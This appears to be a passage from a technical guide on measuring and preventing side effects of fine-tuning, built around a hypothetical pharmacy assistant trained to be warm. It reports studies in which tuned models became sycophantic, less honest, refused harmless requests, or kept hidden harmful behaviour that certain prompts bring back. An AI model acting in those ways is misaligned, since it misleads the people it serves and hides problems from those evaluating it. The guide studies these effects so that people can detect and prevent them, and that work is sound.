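3. Write each ordinary question in several registers, and check that the right answer stays the same.
4. Have each model write its answers in full, as it would for a customer, and grade the text.
5. Count unreadable, evasive and wrong answers separately.
6. Compare the models question by question. Do the same for product questions, to see what the training gained.

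Adding a sentence about the customer's feelings to a question can also make the message longer and chattier. To control for this, Ibrahim and colleagues included a version that added only small talk ("I was talking to some friends about this yesterday"), which their emotional versions also contained. If accuracy falls with the small talk alone, emotion isn't the cause. They wrote five statements for each emotion so that no result depended on a single phrase, and they paired each question with the same statement for every model.

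Halden can check whether a rewritten question keeps its meaning by showing a pharmacist only the rewritten version and comparing her answer with the answer to the original. This is a stricter test than asking the model that rewrote the question whether the meaning is the same.

Checking the register itself is harder. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compares texts with human writing from the same register by counting 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. The counts become stable only at about 400 tokens, far longer than most customers' messages. Halden could instead mix its casual test questions with real messages and see whether staff can pick out the invented ones.

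### Sorting the answers

A warm model can fail to give the right answer in several ways:

| Result | Possible answer to "Do antibiotics help with a cold?" |
|---|---|
| Right | "I'm afraid not, you poor thing. A virus causes colds, and antibiotics only work on bacteria." |
| Wrong | "They do! You should feel better by the weekend." |
| Evasive | "It's great that you're looking after yourself. Listen to your body and do what feels right." |
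| Unreadable | A set of bullets that breaks off before the verdict |

Evasive answers need their own category because graders can't classify them consistently as correct or incorrect. In one test, the GPT-4o model that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm was asked how to protect yourself from someone you suspect of being a witch. It recommended gathering information and listening to your instincts. The grading prompt allowed only "correct" and "incorrect", and its rules didn't cover an answer that neither supported nor contradicted the correct answer.

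Refusals also count as evasive, but a program that searches for set phrases can misidentify them. Ibrahim and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't" and "I'm sorry, but", which would also match a sympathetic answer that begins "I can't imagine how worried you must be". After warmth training, refusals on the trivia questions rose from 14 to 147 for Mistral-Small and from 7 to 93 for Qwen-2.5-32B. Some of these may have been sympathetic answers, since models rarely have a reason to refuse trivia. The study left refusals out of its trivia scores, so any answer mistaken for a refusal would have been missing from the comparison.

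A fine-tuned model can also give wrong or strange answers because it brings in its training subject where it doesn't belong. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a LessWrong forum post about a class project at Georgia Tech, describes this problem. The students fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, including customer support, finance and fiction, and had GPT-4o judge whether the models had become harmful in general. Many of the answers GPT-4o marked as harmful were really story-like text, database queries or JSON in reply to serious questions.

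The post distinguishes three levels of generalization, which also apply to Halden:

- The model does what it learned in the situation it learned it for. Halden's model answers a product question in short bullets.
- Material from the training subject appears in answers to other questions that leave room for it. Asked what might help a cough, the model recommends Halden Night Syrup and nothing else.
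- The model behaves differently in general. It gives careless advice on subjects unrelated to the training.

The students described the training data to the judge and told it to count only general changes in behaviour, which lowered the measured rate of harmful answers. In a comment on the post, a researcher who had worked on the original study of emergent misalignment says this distinction is crucial when comparing models, since one may score worse than another only because its training subject comes up more in its answers.

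Halden shouldn't use that filter to decide whether an answer is safe. The new prompt also discounted cases where the finance model merely gave poor medical advice. In another case, the customer-support model told a user that he could safely put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The post attributes this to lost ability rather than a harmful persona, but the user would be in just as much danger. Halden should first count every bad answer, then sort them by cause.

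### How many questions the test needs

As in the comparison of warm and no-tone models, only questions whose result changes matter here. Suppose tuning changes 10% of all answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The result changes on 15% of the questions, and accuracy falls by 5 percentage points.

McNemar's test, which Ibrahim and colleagues used, checks whether the changes go in one direction more often than chance would explain. If training had no net effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to get better or worse. With 47 answers worse and 23 better, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

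A standard approximation gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 · √d + 0.842 · √(d − c²))² / c²

where d is the share of questions whose result changes and c is the change in accuracy. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. For d = 0.15 and c = 0.05:

n = (0.759 + 0.323)² / 0.0025 ≈ 469

Detecting smaller changes takes many more questions. With the same d, a 2-point fall would need about 2,940. A higher d also raises the number. If the result changes on a quarter of the questions, a 5-point fall would need about 780. The developer can estimate d from a trial with 100 questions. If the models pick their words at random, as chat models usually do, some answers will change between runs without any training, so it's also worth running the initial model twice to measure this.

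To show that training hurt casual questions more than formal ones, the developer has to compare two changes, each with its own random variation. If the two are unrelated, their variances add, and the number of questions is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.842)² · (d₁ + d₂) / c²

where c is now the difference between the two changes. With 15% of results changing in each register, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 940 questions, each asked in both registers. If the difference is only 2.5 points, it takes nearly 3,800. The requirement falls somewhat if the same questions tend to go wrong in both registers.

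These formulas treat every question as independent, but ten questions about one leaflet may all fail for the same reason. Shi and colleagues handled this with a paired cluster bootstrap. This method draws source documents at random, with repeats, and keeps all the questions from each one, with both models' results. It then recalculates the change in accuracy. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives a margin of error that allows for the shared sources.

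A developer who checks many registers and kinds of error will find some apparent changes by chance. Shi and colleagues corrected for all 36 possible comparisons among their eight training methods and the initial model. Halden can keep the problem manageable by choosing one main comparison in advance and treating the others as leads to follow up.

### Averages over customers

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 60% of Halden's customers write plainly, 30% casually and 10% in distress, with these invented error rates:

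| Wording | Share of customers (%) | Errors before (%) | Errors after (%) | Extra errors per 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 5 | 6 | 60 |
| Casual | 30 | 6 | 9 | 90 |
| Distressed | 10 | 8 | 20 | 120 |
| All | 100 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 270 |

The average error rate after training is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 20 = 8.3%, only 2.7 points higher than before. But distressed customers, who make up a tenth of the traffic, receive 44% of the extra errors and now get a wrong answer one time in five.

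If Halden drew 469 test questions in these proportions, only about 47 would come from distressed customers. The model would get about four of them wrong before training and nine afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Halden would do better to test equal numbers of questions in each wording and then weight the error rates by traffic share. Without the weighting, the average error rate after training would be 11.7%, which is higher than the true rate across all customers.

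Averaging over different tests can hide a loss, since a gain in programming may cancel a fall in medical knowledge. Shi and colleagues avoid this by counting any gain as zero when they average the declines, and they also record the largest single fall. But random ups and downs then no longer cancel, so even an unchanged model would usually show a small decline.

### Tests that miss the damage

Likelihood scoring alone can fail to show that a model has stopped writing useful answers. In the experiments with domain facts, scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU hardly changed while written answers got much worse.

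Testing only with plain prompts can miss just as much. Warmth training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only a quarter of a point on plain questions, but by 13 points when the user sounded sad. GPT-4o lost more on plain questions (4.1 points) than on sad ones (2.3 points), so Halden can't assume that the largest loss will always appear in the same register.

Another weak method compares the meaning of the model's answers with that of reference answers. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, used it to check whether training for a conversational tone had harmed the content. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write 10,000 questions and answers from Wikipedia and rephrase the answers as speech. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and two OpenAI models on up to 9,000 of these examples.

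The tone changed as intended. After training, 97.4% of Llama's answers counted as conversational, compared with 23.1% when the initial model had only a prompt asking for that tone. The measure was a readability score based on word and sentence length, so a curt answer would also score well.

To measure content, Marquardt and Brule converted each answer and its reference into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity between answers and references rose in every training condition, for example from 0.79 to 0.86 in one version of Llama. They concluded that fine-tuning hadn't reduced content quality.

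That conclusion doesn't follow, because the reference answers were already in the conversational style. A model could move closer to them by copying their tone and length, without getting more facts right. The results fit this explanation. Two versions of Llama trained on the same 9,000 examples differed mainly in numerical precision. One gave conversational answers 51% of the time and scored 0.82 for similarity, while the other reached 97% and 0.85. The second version may also have learned the facts better, but the similarity score can't separate that from the change in style.

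Embeddings can also overlook the small differences that make an answer wrong. One training answer gives 1967 as the year a swimming pool closed. An answer that gave 1976 would be wrong but would probably have a very similar embedding. The same could happen if Halden's model changed "four hours between doses" to "two hours between doses". Marquardt and Brule never scored factual accuracy. Their sponsor, Restack, sells software for running fine-tuned models, so it had an interest in the result.

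### Checking the automatic judge

Halden will probably need a language model to grade thousands of written answers. Shi and colleagues scored the domain questions with three judge models from different families. Each judge compared the answer with a card listing the facts it had to contain, and an answer counted as right only if at least two judges found every fact supported. A fact card makes grading less subjective, but a judge may still grade some styles more leniently than others.

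Overall agreement with people doesn't rule this out. Suppose people and the judge both grade 100 answers from each of two models:

| Model | Right according to people | Right according to the judge | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-tone control | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Warm model | 80 | 90 | 90 |

The judge rejects ten correct neutral answers and accepts ten wrong warm ones. It agrees with people 90% of the time on each model, about as often as GPT-4o agreed with the human graders in the warmth study. Yet its scores make the warm model look 20 points more accurate when the two models are equally accurate. Evaluators therefore have to check agreement separately for each model and register, using human graders who don't know which model wrote each answer.

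A more direct test is to give the judge the same content in different styles. Halden's copywriter could take 50 correct and 50 wrong answers and write a plain and a warm version of each. If the judge passes more of the wrong answers when they are warm, its scores favor warmth in a way that would hide errors, which a test using only correct answers would miss.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running significance tests on a judge's raw scores. In his simulations, for many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight preference for one style looks statistically significant. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher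 to publish a false result.

He recommends using a smaller set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it, a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

corrected accuracy = judge's accuracy on all answers + (human accuracy − judge's accuracy on the labelled answers)

Suppose the judge accepts 88% of 1,000 warm answers. People have labelled 100 of those answers and accepted 80, while the judge accepts 86 of the same 100. The corrected accuracy is then 88 + (80 − 86) = 82%. The developer should calculate the correction separately for each model, because the judge's bias may differ between models.

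The labels limit how precise the correction can be. If people and the judge disagree on 10 of those 100 answers, the 95% margin of error from the labels alone is about 6 points, more than the 5-point change Halden wants to detect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also found that corrected estimates can become unstable with small sets of labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that developers can narrow the margin by carefully choosing which types of response to label. It also gives a correction that, under an assumption about the judge, remains valid when the labelled answers differ from the test answers. A judge swayed by warmth might not meet that assumption, so labelling answers from every model is safer.

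The examples in the judge's prompt can also bias it. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of accepted and rejected examples. Too many accepted examples raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one test and 15.6 on another, without improving agreement with people. Too many rejected examples had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but not the judge's mistakes on individual answers. The paper recommends balancing the examples, averaging results over at least four selections of them, and checking the judge against people on each kind of material.

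### Searching for failures nobody expected

A fixed set of questions finds only the failures that its author thought to look for. Murray and colleagues, who found models rejecting correct sums and refusing harmless requests, used an automated search called SURF. The developer describes an unwanted behaviour in a rubric, such as "gives a shorter answer than the customer needs", and SURF looks for prompts that bring it out:

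1. Start with a large list of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is about cars" or "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took theirs from the prompts in Tülu 3's training data.
2. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. Repeat this until there are about 360 candidate prompts.
3. Give the prompts to the model under test, and have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
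4. Keep the prompts with the highest scores so far.
5. Give each attribute a weight based on the saved prompts, and use the weights to draw attributes for the next round.

The weight of an attribute is the sum of the scores of the saved prompts that contain it:

w(a) = Σⱼ sⱼ · [a ∈ Aⱼ]

where sⱼ is the score of saved prompt j, Aⱼ is its set of attributes, and the bracket equals 1 if the attribute is in the set and 0 if not. Suppose three prompts remain. One about medicine from a distressed customer scores 90, one with a numbered list from a distressed customer scores 80, and a casual one about medicine scores 40. The weights are 170 for distress, 130 for medicine, 80 for the list and 40 for casual wording, a total of 420. SURF will therefore draw distress about 40% of the time in the next round and casual wording about 10%. Murray and colleagues ran several searches in parallel because each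 one tends to settle on a different group of attributes.

The weights show which attributes appear in failing prompts, not which ones cause the failures. Medicine gets a high weight in the example, but distress might have caused the worst answer. The judge also gives higher scores to surprising answers and realistic prompts, so its scores reflect more than the severity of the failure. SURF can't find a failure that the rubric doesn't describe, and it can't easily produce prompts written in a way that the list of attributes doesn't cover. Halden should add attributes from its own customers' messages and run the failing prompts on the initial model too, since many of the failures may predate the fine-tuning.

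Murray and colleagues tested one question at a time, whereas customers often ask several in one conversation. When the researchers put earlier exchanges before a question about an invention, Tülu 3 wrongly rejected true facts less often, even when those exchanges showed it rejecting claims. Halden should therefore repeat the failing prompts in a longer conversation.

### Tracing a failure to the training data

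Once Halden has a failure, it needs to identify which examples to change. Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, for this. Before any search, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each prompt in the training data and ten of each answer. TURF converts the descriptions into embeddings and sorts those of the prompts into 25,000 groups of similar meaning.

TURF starts with a bad answer and has one judge describe it in ten ways without seeing the rubric, because judges that see the rubric tend to report only that the answer broke it. A second judge, which sees the rubric, picks the three descriptions that best explain the failure. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data and counts how many of the corresponding prompts fall into each group. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt whose group has the highest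 count.

In one example, a user asks the model to explain mergesort, a way of sorting lists, in ten words or fewer and without code. The model gives a long answer containing code. Among the 1,000 matches, 847 come from prompts that mention a programming concept, 312 from prompts that mention Python and 3 from prompts in Korean. The model has apparently learned to answer programming questions with code, whatever the user asks for.

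TURF doesn't compare a feature's count with how common the feature is in the whole dataset, so a high count can mislead. If 85% of all training prompts mentioned programming, 847 matches would be unremarkable. A feature with a low count can still be a real cause. When Tülu 3 generated claims that its developer had made other companies' models, the count was only 212, but the training data had just 220 prompts about the model's identity. Halden can divide each feature's share of the matches by its share of the whole dataset to see which features stand out.

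TURF also needs the training data. Halden has its own examples but probably not those used to train the initial model, so TURF can't trace a habit that model already had. Murray and colleagues applied it only to SFT data, not to later reinforcement learning. Even a convincing match has to be confirmed by retraining, as in the experiments on inventions.

The developer can start with an easier check, which is to add the suspected trigger to ordinary test questions and see whether the behaviour becomes more common. Murray and colleagues did this after noticing that Tülu 3 gave short answers in some languages. When asked in English how many planets there are, it gave the number and named them all, but when asked in Malay, it gave only the number. Halden could do the same by rewriting casual health questions formally. If the tuned model's answers become much shorter and the initial model's don't,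 the habit probably came from Halden's own examples.

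## Preventing side effects through the training data

Once Halden's developer knows which examples cause an unwanted habit, the developer can rewrite them, change their prompts, or add missing examples. Replaying the initial model's own answers can protect its general abilities, but the developer still has to decide how the new answers should sound and which questions to pair them with.

### Matching the tone to the request

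Halden could use warmth only where it suits the question. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues tested this on a new set of 4,803 examples, taken from the training portions of ten datasets. They gave each dataset one of four tones:

| Tone | Kind of prompt | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | School mathematics, logic puzzles, legal questions | 1,900 |
| Firm | Prompts that tempt a model to agree with a mistaken user | 703 |
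| Professional | Medical and safety questions | 1,400 |
| Warm | Mental-health conversations | 800 |

GPT-4o answered every prompt twice, once in the assigned tone (the adaptive version) and once in a warm tone. The researchers then trained the same three models on each version.

Both versions did much less harm to factual accuracy than the warm ShareGPT conversations had. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by an average of 1 point with the warm version, 0 with the adaptive version and 6.7 with the warm ShareGPT conversations. Training on the benchmark's questions can't explain this improvement, because the new set contained none from TriviaQA. But some of the better results in mathematics, logic and medicine could be due to practice, since the training and test questions in those subjects came from the same datasets.

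Shi, Mehreen and colleagues credit the closer match between the training data and the tests. But the new set was also less than a third the size of the ShareGPT set, and the models gained less warmth from it. On the counselling test, scored out of 5, warm training raised Llama-3.1-8B's empathy by 0.14 with the new set and by 0.81 with ShareGPT. Qwen3-8B's score fell by 0.39 with the new set. Some of the damage may have disappeared because the training changed the models less. A random sample of 4,803 ShareGPT conversations would have been a useful control.

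The choice of tone mattered most on MASK, the honesty test. The table gives the percentage of honest answers, including those from an adaptive version of the ShareGPT data:

| Model | Initial | New set, warm | New set, adaptive | ShareGPT, original answers | ShareGPT, warm | ShareGPT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 27 | 42 | 34 | 42 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 22 | 51 | 63 | 65 | 68 |
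| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 55 | 62 | 42 | 57 | 72 |

The adaptive version beat the warm one in all six comparisons. With only 125 items, the smallest gaps (3 and 7 points) could be due to chance, but the others are probably too large. In the new set, both versions had the same prompts and the same author, so neither the corpus nor the authorship can explain the difference. How the answers were written affected honesty, and applying warmth everywhere was worse than matching the tone to the request. At least for this test, the claim that warmth is not the root cause looks too strong.

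The results still don't isolate the effect of warmth, because the adaptive version also added firm replies to mistaken users. GPT-4o wrote new answers for each version, so some of its warm replies may have agreed with users' mistakes. On ShareGPT, the warm rewrites produced more honest models than the original answers did, which is hard to explain if warmth makes models dishonest. The firm examples may have helped more than the absence of warmth.

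Fine-tuning on ShareGPT reduced factual accuracy even when the answers had an adaptive tone. TriviaQA scores fell by an average of 8 points with the adaptive version and 7 points with the original answers.

The gains against sycophancy were small. The share of answers that didn't follow the user's view rose from 3.7% to 9.6% for Llama, from 6.4% to 7.9% for Qwen3 and from 4.3% to 5.6% for DeepSeek-R1. The test questions cover philosophy, politics and language research, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would correct a customer's medical mistake. Llama's programming score also fell from 43% to 32% after adaptive training, though it rose to 50% after warm training. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 remained less honest on MASK than before training.

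A system prompt worked better than the adaptive dataset for Llama. The prompt told the untuned model to put accuracy before tone and to correct wrong beliefs clearly. With this prompt, Llama scored 85% on MASK and gave non-sycophantic answers 23% of the time. It beat the adaptive model on every one of the eleven tests except safety. Halden should try such a prompt before it pays for a new dataset.

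Shi, Mehreen and colleagues acknowledge that assigning one tone to a whole dataset is coarse. The mother who has a cough before her daughter's wedding asks a medical question, is upset and is mistaken about antibiotics, so three of the four tones could apply to her message. Halden would do better to choose a tone for each part of an answer, with a sympathetic opening and a firm verdict.

### Crossing registers with answer types

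In Halden's mixed data, formal questions always have short answers and casual ones always have full answers. To break that link, the developer can include every type of answer in every register, in the same proportions. Here is one way to divide 6,000 examples:

| Question and answer | Formal | Casual | Distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product question, short answer | 720 | 720 | 360 | 1,800 |
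| Product question, full answer | 480 | 480 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Health question, short answer | 240 | 240 | 120 | 600 |
| Health question, full answer | 960 | 960 | 480 | 2,400 |
| All | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 6,000 |

Short answers make up 40% of each register's column, so the register no longer predicts the length. The cells don't have to be equal, as long as every row has the same split between registers. Halden can write each question in all three registers and keep the substance of the answer the same. A distressed customer can still get a sentence of sympathy, because Halden wants that link between wording and tone.

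Even a few crossed examples make the wrong rule fit the training data much worse. In the earlier toy model, a rule based only on wording gave a formal health question a 98% chance of a short answer. If the training data pair that question with a full answer, that example adds about 4 to the loss, compared with 0.02 under a rule that ignores wording. When one example in 20 breaks the old pattern, the average loss under the wording rule is about 12 times as high. A large model could still memorize the exceptions, so Halden has to test the result on new questions.

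The closest trial of this idea varied the situation a user described, not the register. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, training a separate model for each subject. Adding 1,080 harmless general examples cut harmful answers to plain questions from 34–38% to 2–6%. But diluting the bad data left a hidden effect, because harmful answers returned when a sentence about a situation from the training subject came before the question.

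Mai and Kaczér then replaced half of the harmless examples with copies of the other half. To each copy they added a situation sentence taken from a random prompt in the fine-tuning data, and left the harmless answer unchanged. They also tested copies with no added sentence and copies with a sentence from everyday chats. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers when the test question came with a sentence about the training subject:

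| Harmless examples in the training mix | Security (%) | Legal (%) | Medical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half are exact copies | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Half are copies with an everyday sentence | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Half are copies with a sentence from the fine-tuning data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

The number of harmless examples was the same in every row, so the improvement came from the added sentences. Much of the improvement came from showing the model any situation followed by an ordinary request and a good answer. The models still learned the narrow task, giving bad advice over 90% of the time when asked about their training subject. On four harmless fine-tuning tasks, the method never scored more than 1.3 points below plain fine-tuning.

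The trial used one model and measured harm, not factual accuracy. The method also covers only the cues that appear in the fine-tuning prompts. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *When Style Breaks Safety* and found that safety examples protect a model better when their style matches that of the fine-tuning data.

Halden shouldn't copy sentences between prompts automatically. Mai and Kaczér kept each answer the same regardless of the sentence they added, but "I'm pregnant" changes the right answer to many questions about medicines. If the answer in the training data doesn't change, the model could learn to ignore information a pharmacist would notice. Someone at Halden has to check that each added sentence leaves the answer correct.

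### Warm answers that disagree

Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest accuracy gap between the warm and original models when users were both emotional and wrong. Halden's copywriter could write only accurate, kind training answers and still include no replies to mistaken customers. The model would then have to infer from the other examples how to answer such a customer kindly.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B on mathematics problems in which the user proposes a correct solution and the model praises it, then works through the steps. Although the praise was always deserved, the trained model became more likely to confirm wrong solutions. The training data were equally consistent with always agreeing with the user and with agreeing only when the user is right.

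The missing examples need sympathy and a clear correction in the same answer. *FIGS* (2026) contains 50 pairs of replies, built for testing, that make the difference easy to see. Both replies in a pair have the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion that the facts support and the other simply agrees with the user. For the mother's message, a pair might look like this:

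| Part of the reply | Warm disagreement | Warm agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "I'm so sorry, what awful timing." | The same |
| Reasoning | "A virus causes colds, and antibiotics only act on bacteria." | The same |
| Conclusion | "So antibiotics won't help with this cold." | "But with the wedding so close, it's worth asking for some." |

Halden can use the left-hand reply as an SFT example, or use both replies for preference training, with the right-hand reply as the rejected answer. Because the two replies are equally warm, tone doesn't distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one.

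An automatic filter for sycophancy might remove the examples Halden needs. *FIGS* reproduces several warm replies that the scorer for ELEPHANT, an older sycophancy test, flagged even though they challenged the user. One began by saying the user wasn't malicious, then told him he had caused real harm and should own his mistake.

There is little evidence from training. Wichers and colleagues included a comparison model trained on data in which some users were wrong and the model corrected them, but they didn't study whether the corrections were kind. The 703 firm examples in the adaptive dataset also teach disagreement, but without warmth. Training on the warm version of that dataset, which has friendly responses to the same prompts, left sycophancy unchanged in Llama and Qwen3 and lowered honesty in all three models. Asking for warmth apparently doesn't guarantee useful disagreement, so Halden's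 staff would have to check each conclusion. None of these experiments trained a model on verified warm disagreements and then measured its accuracy with distressed customers.

The training data should also include customers whose beliefs are correct. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims about inventions after training on too many false ones, and a pharmacy assistant could likewise learn to contradict anyone who sounds upset if the upset customers in its data are usually wrong. Of the 1,200 distressed questions in the table above, Halden might have 400 customers state a correct belief, 400 a false one and 400 none. The calm questions should have the same split, so that distress doesn't predict whether the customer is wrong.

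### Naming the unwanted trait in the training prompt

Sometimes a developer can't remove an unwanted trait from the training answers without losing most of the data. With inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the answers unchanged and adds an instruction to each training prompt asking for that trait. The developer then removes the instruction when the model is deployed.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to do both. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

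Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model everywhere. A Spanish word with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss sum, but only 0.7 if the instruction raises its probability to 0.5. The capitals remain surprising and continue to change the weights. Tan and colleagues supported this explanation by teaching a small model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

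The hard part for Halden is choosing which trait to name in the training prompt. Wichers and colleagues inoculated the mathematics model with instructions to praise the user, which reduced the praise but mostly not the sycophancy. Most instructions that treated the user's solution as correct did reduce sycophancy. Halden wants to keep the kind words, so its training prompt should request agreement ("Behave as if whatever the customer believes is correct") without mentioning warmth.

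Small changes in an instruction's wording can weaken its effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest trying each instruction on the initial model and choosing the one that elicits the most unwanted behaviour. In four of the five cases they tested, this measure's correlation with success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the model didn't follow the instructions at all, so the measure was useless.

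Inoculation can also weaken an accidental link in the training data when the developer can describe the link but can't add examples to balance it. Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score and every other review had a low one. A model trained without inoculation did badly on test reviews with the opposite pattern. Stating the pattern in the training prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy. If Halden couldn't write the missing examples, it could try adding "Formal questions get short answers" to its training prompts.

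Inoculated models can still show the trait, though. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the dataset's special format. They then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time. When the training instruction was restored, the successfully inoculated models gave it almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

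In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. It later gave harmful answers under harmless system prompts, including one that told it to be "maximally truth-seeking". This matters to Halden because its live system prompt might well say "Never agree with a customer who is wrong", which closely resembles the inoculation instruction but means the opposite. The developer should therefore also test several variations of the live prompt.

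Searching for similar words won't find every trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by their wording, their meaning and the internal state they produced in the tuned model. The internal state best predicted which prompts brought the behaviour back. The result is a correlation and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

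Training a model on answers it wrote itself seems to reduce side effects. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, then asked it unrelated questions under the instruction used in training. It gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time when it had written the training answers itself and 21.6% of the time when another model had. The benefit was less consistent in other models.

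A fixed instruction can also make the wanted behaviour depend on that instruction. In Tan and colleagues' GPT-4.1 experiment, inoculating against Spanish made the model worse at learning to write in capital letters. Using many different wordings of the instruction can restore the wanted behaviour, but often brings back some of the unwanted behaviour.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced both problems with a small set of clean examples, which showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They paired these with varied ordinary prompts and kept the inoculation instruction on all the other examples. The clean examples made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. Across six pairs of traits, including one with sycophancy as the unwanted trait, this method suppressed the unwanted trait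 better than ordinary inoculation and kept more of the wanted one. Training entirely on clean data left even less of the unwanted trait across ordinary prompts than this method did.

If Halden's 6,000 answers were already written and too many flattered the customer, a pharmacist could approve 300 that were both warm and correct. Repeating each one five times would make up 1,500 of the 6,000 training examples, and the other 4,500 would include the instruction to agree. The pharmacist should leave out any answer she doubts, because in tests by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, mixing flawed answers in with the clean ones brought back much of the unwanted trait, while leaving good answers among the inoculated ones did little harm.

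## Preventing side effects through the training method

Even well-chosen examples don't specify how the model should answer everything else. Halden's developer can also change the training method so that the model learns the product facts while its other answers stay close to the initial model's. Or the developer can leave tone out of the training and add it when the assistant runs.

### Replaying the initial model's own answers

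Shi and colleagues designed a method called InstructReplay to prevent the collapse into short answers that they had measured after training on domain facts. It has four steps:

1. Collect 9,600 general prompts. Theirs came from a public dataset, in equal parts instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, programming and translation.
2. Have the initial model answer each prompt once in its normal chat format, using up to 512 tokens. Keep the wrong answers too, because the purpose is to record how the model behaves.
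3. Freeze a copy of the initial model.
4. At every training step, use 32 domain examples and 32 saved answers. Train on the domain examples as usual. On the saved answers, penalize the model for predicting the next token differently from the frozen copy.

The training program minimizes

total loss = L_D + λ · L_R

where L_D is the usual cross-entropy loss on the domain answers, L_R is the replay loss, and λ sets how much the replay loss counts. Shi and colleagues used λ = 0.25. At each position in a saved answer, the penalty is the KL divergence from the initial model:

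KL(h) = Σᵥ p₀(v | h) · log[p₀(v | h) / p_θ(v | h)]

Here h is the prompt plus the saved answer up to that position, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The frozen model gives token v probability p₀, and the model being trained, with weights θ, gives it p_θ. L_R averages KL(h) over the positions in each answer and then over the answers.

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "continue" and "stop", and a saved answer was two tokens long. At the first position both models give the same probabilities, so the penalty is zero. At the second, the initial model gives 0.9 to "continue" and 0.1 to "stop", while the model in training has become terse and gives them 0.4 and 0.6:

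KL = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.6) = 0.730 − 0.179 = 0.551

The penalty averages about 0.275 over the two positions, so after multiplying by λ, it adds 0.069 to the total loss. Training can lower it by making "continue" more probable again after general prompts. The penalty doesn't apply directly to product answers, so the model can still learn to keep those short.

### How eight methods compare

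Shi and colleagues compared InstructReplay with seven other methods on the same three models and two subjects. In the table, "learned" is the rise in confirmed right answers about the new facts, and "forgotten" is the average decline on the five general tests. The last column gives the range of training times across the three models on the biomedical data, excluding the time needed to prepare answers.

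| Method | What it changes | Learned (pp) | Forgotten (pp) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | Nothing | 15.2 | 28.1 | Not reported |
| LoRA | Trains a small adapter | 5.1 | 13.7 | 0.9–1.4 |
| Self-Rewrite | The initial model rewrites the domain answers | 12.7 | 11.5 | 0.7–1.0 |
| SDFT | The model learns from its own answers | 8.5 | 14.2 | 3.6–9.1 |
| DFT | Improbable tokens count less | 2.9 | 30.6 | 0.8–1.1 |
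| RAFT | Refined answers plus feedback on the model's own text | 16.2 | 14.0 | 4.8–7.9 |
| Domain-KL | The KL penalty applies to the domain answers | 14.0 | 20.6 | 1.3–1.9 |
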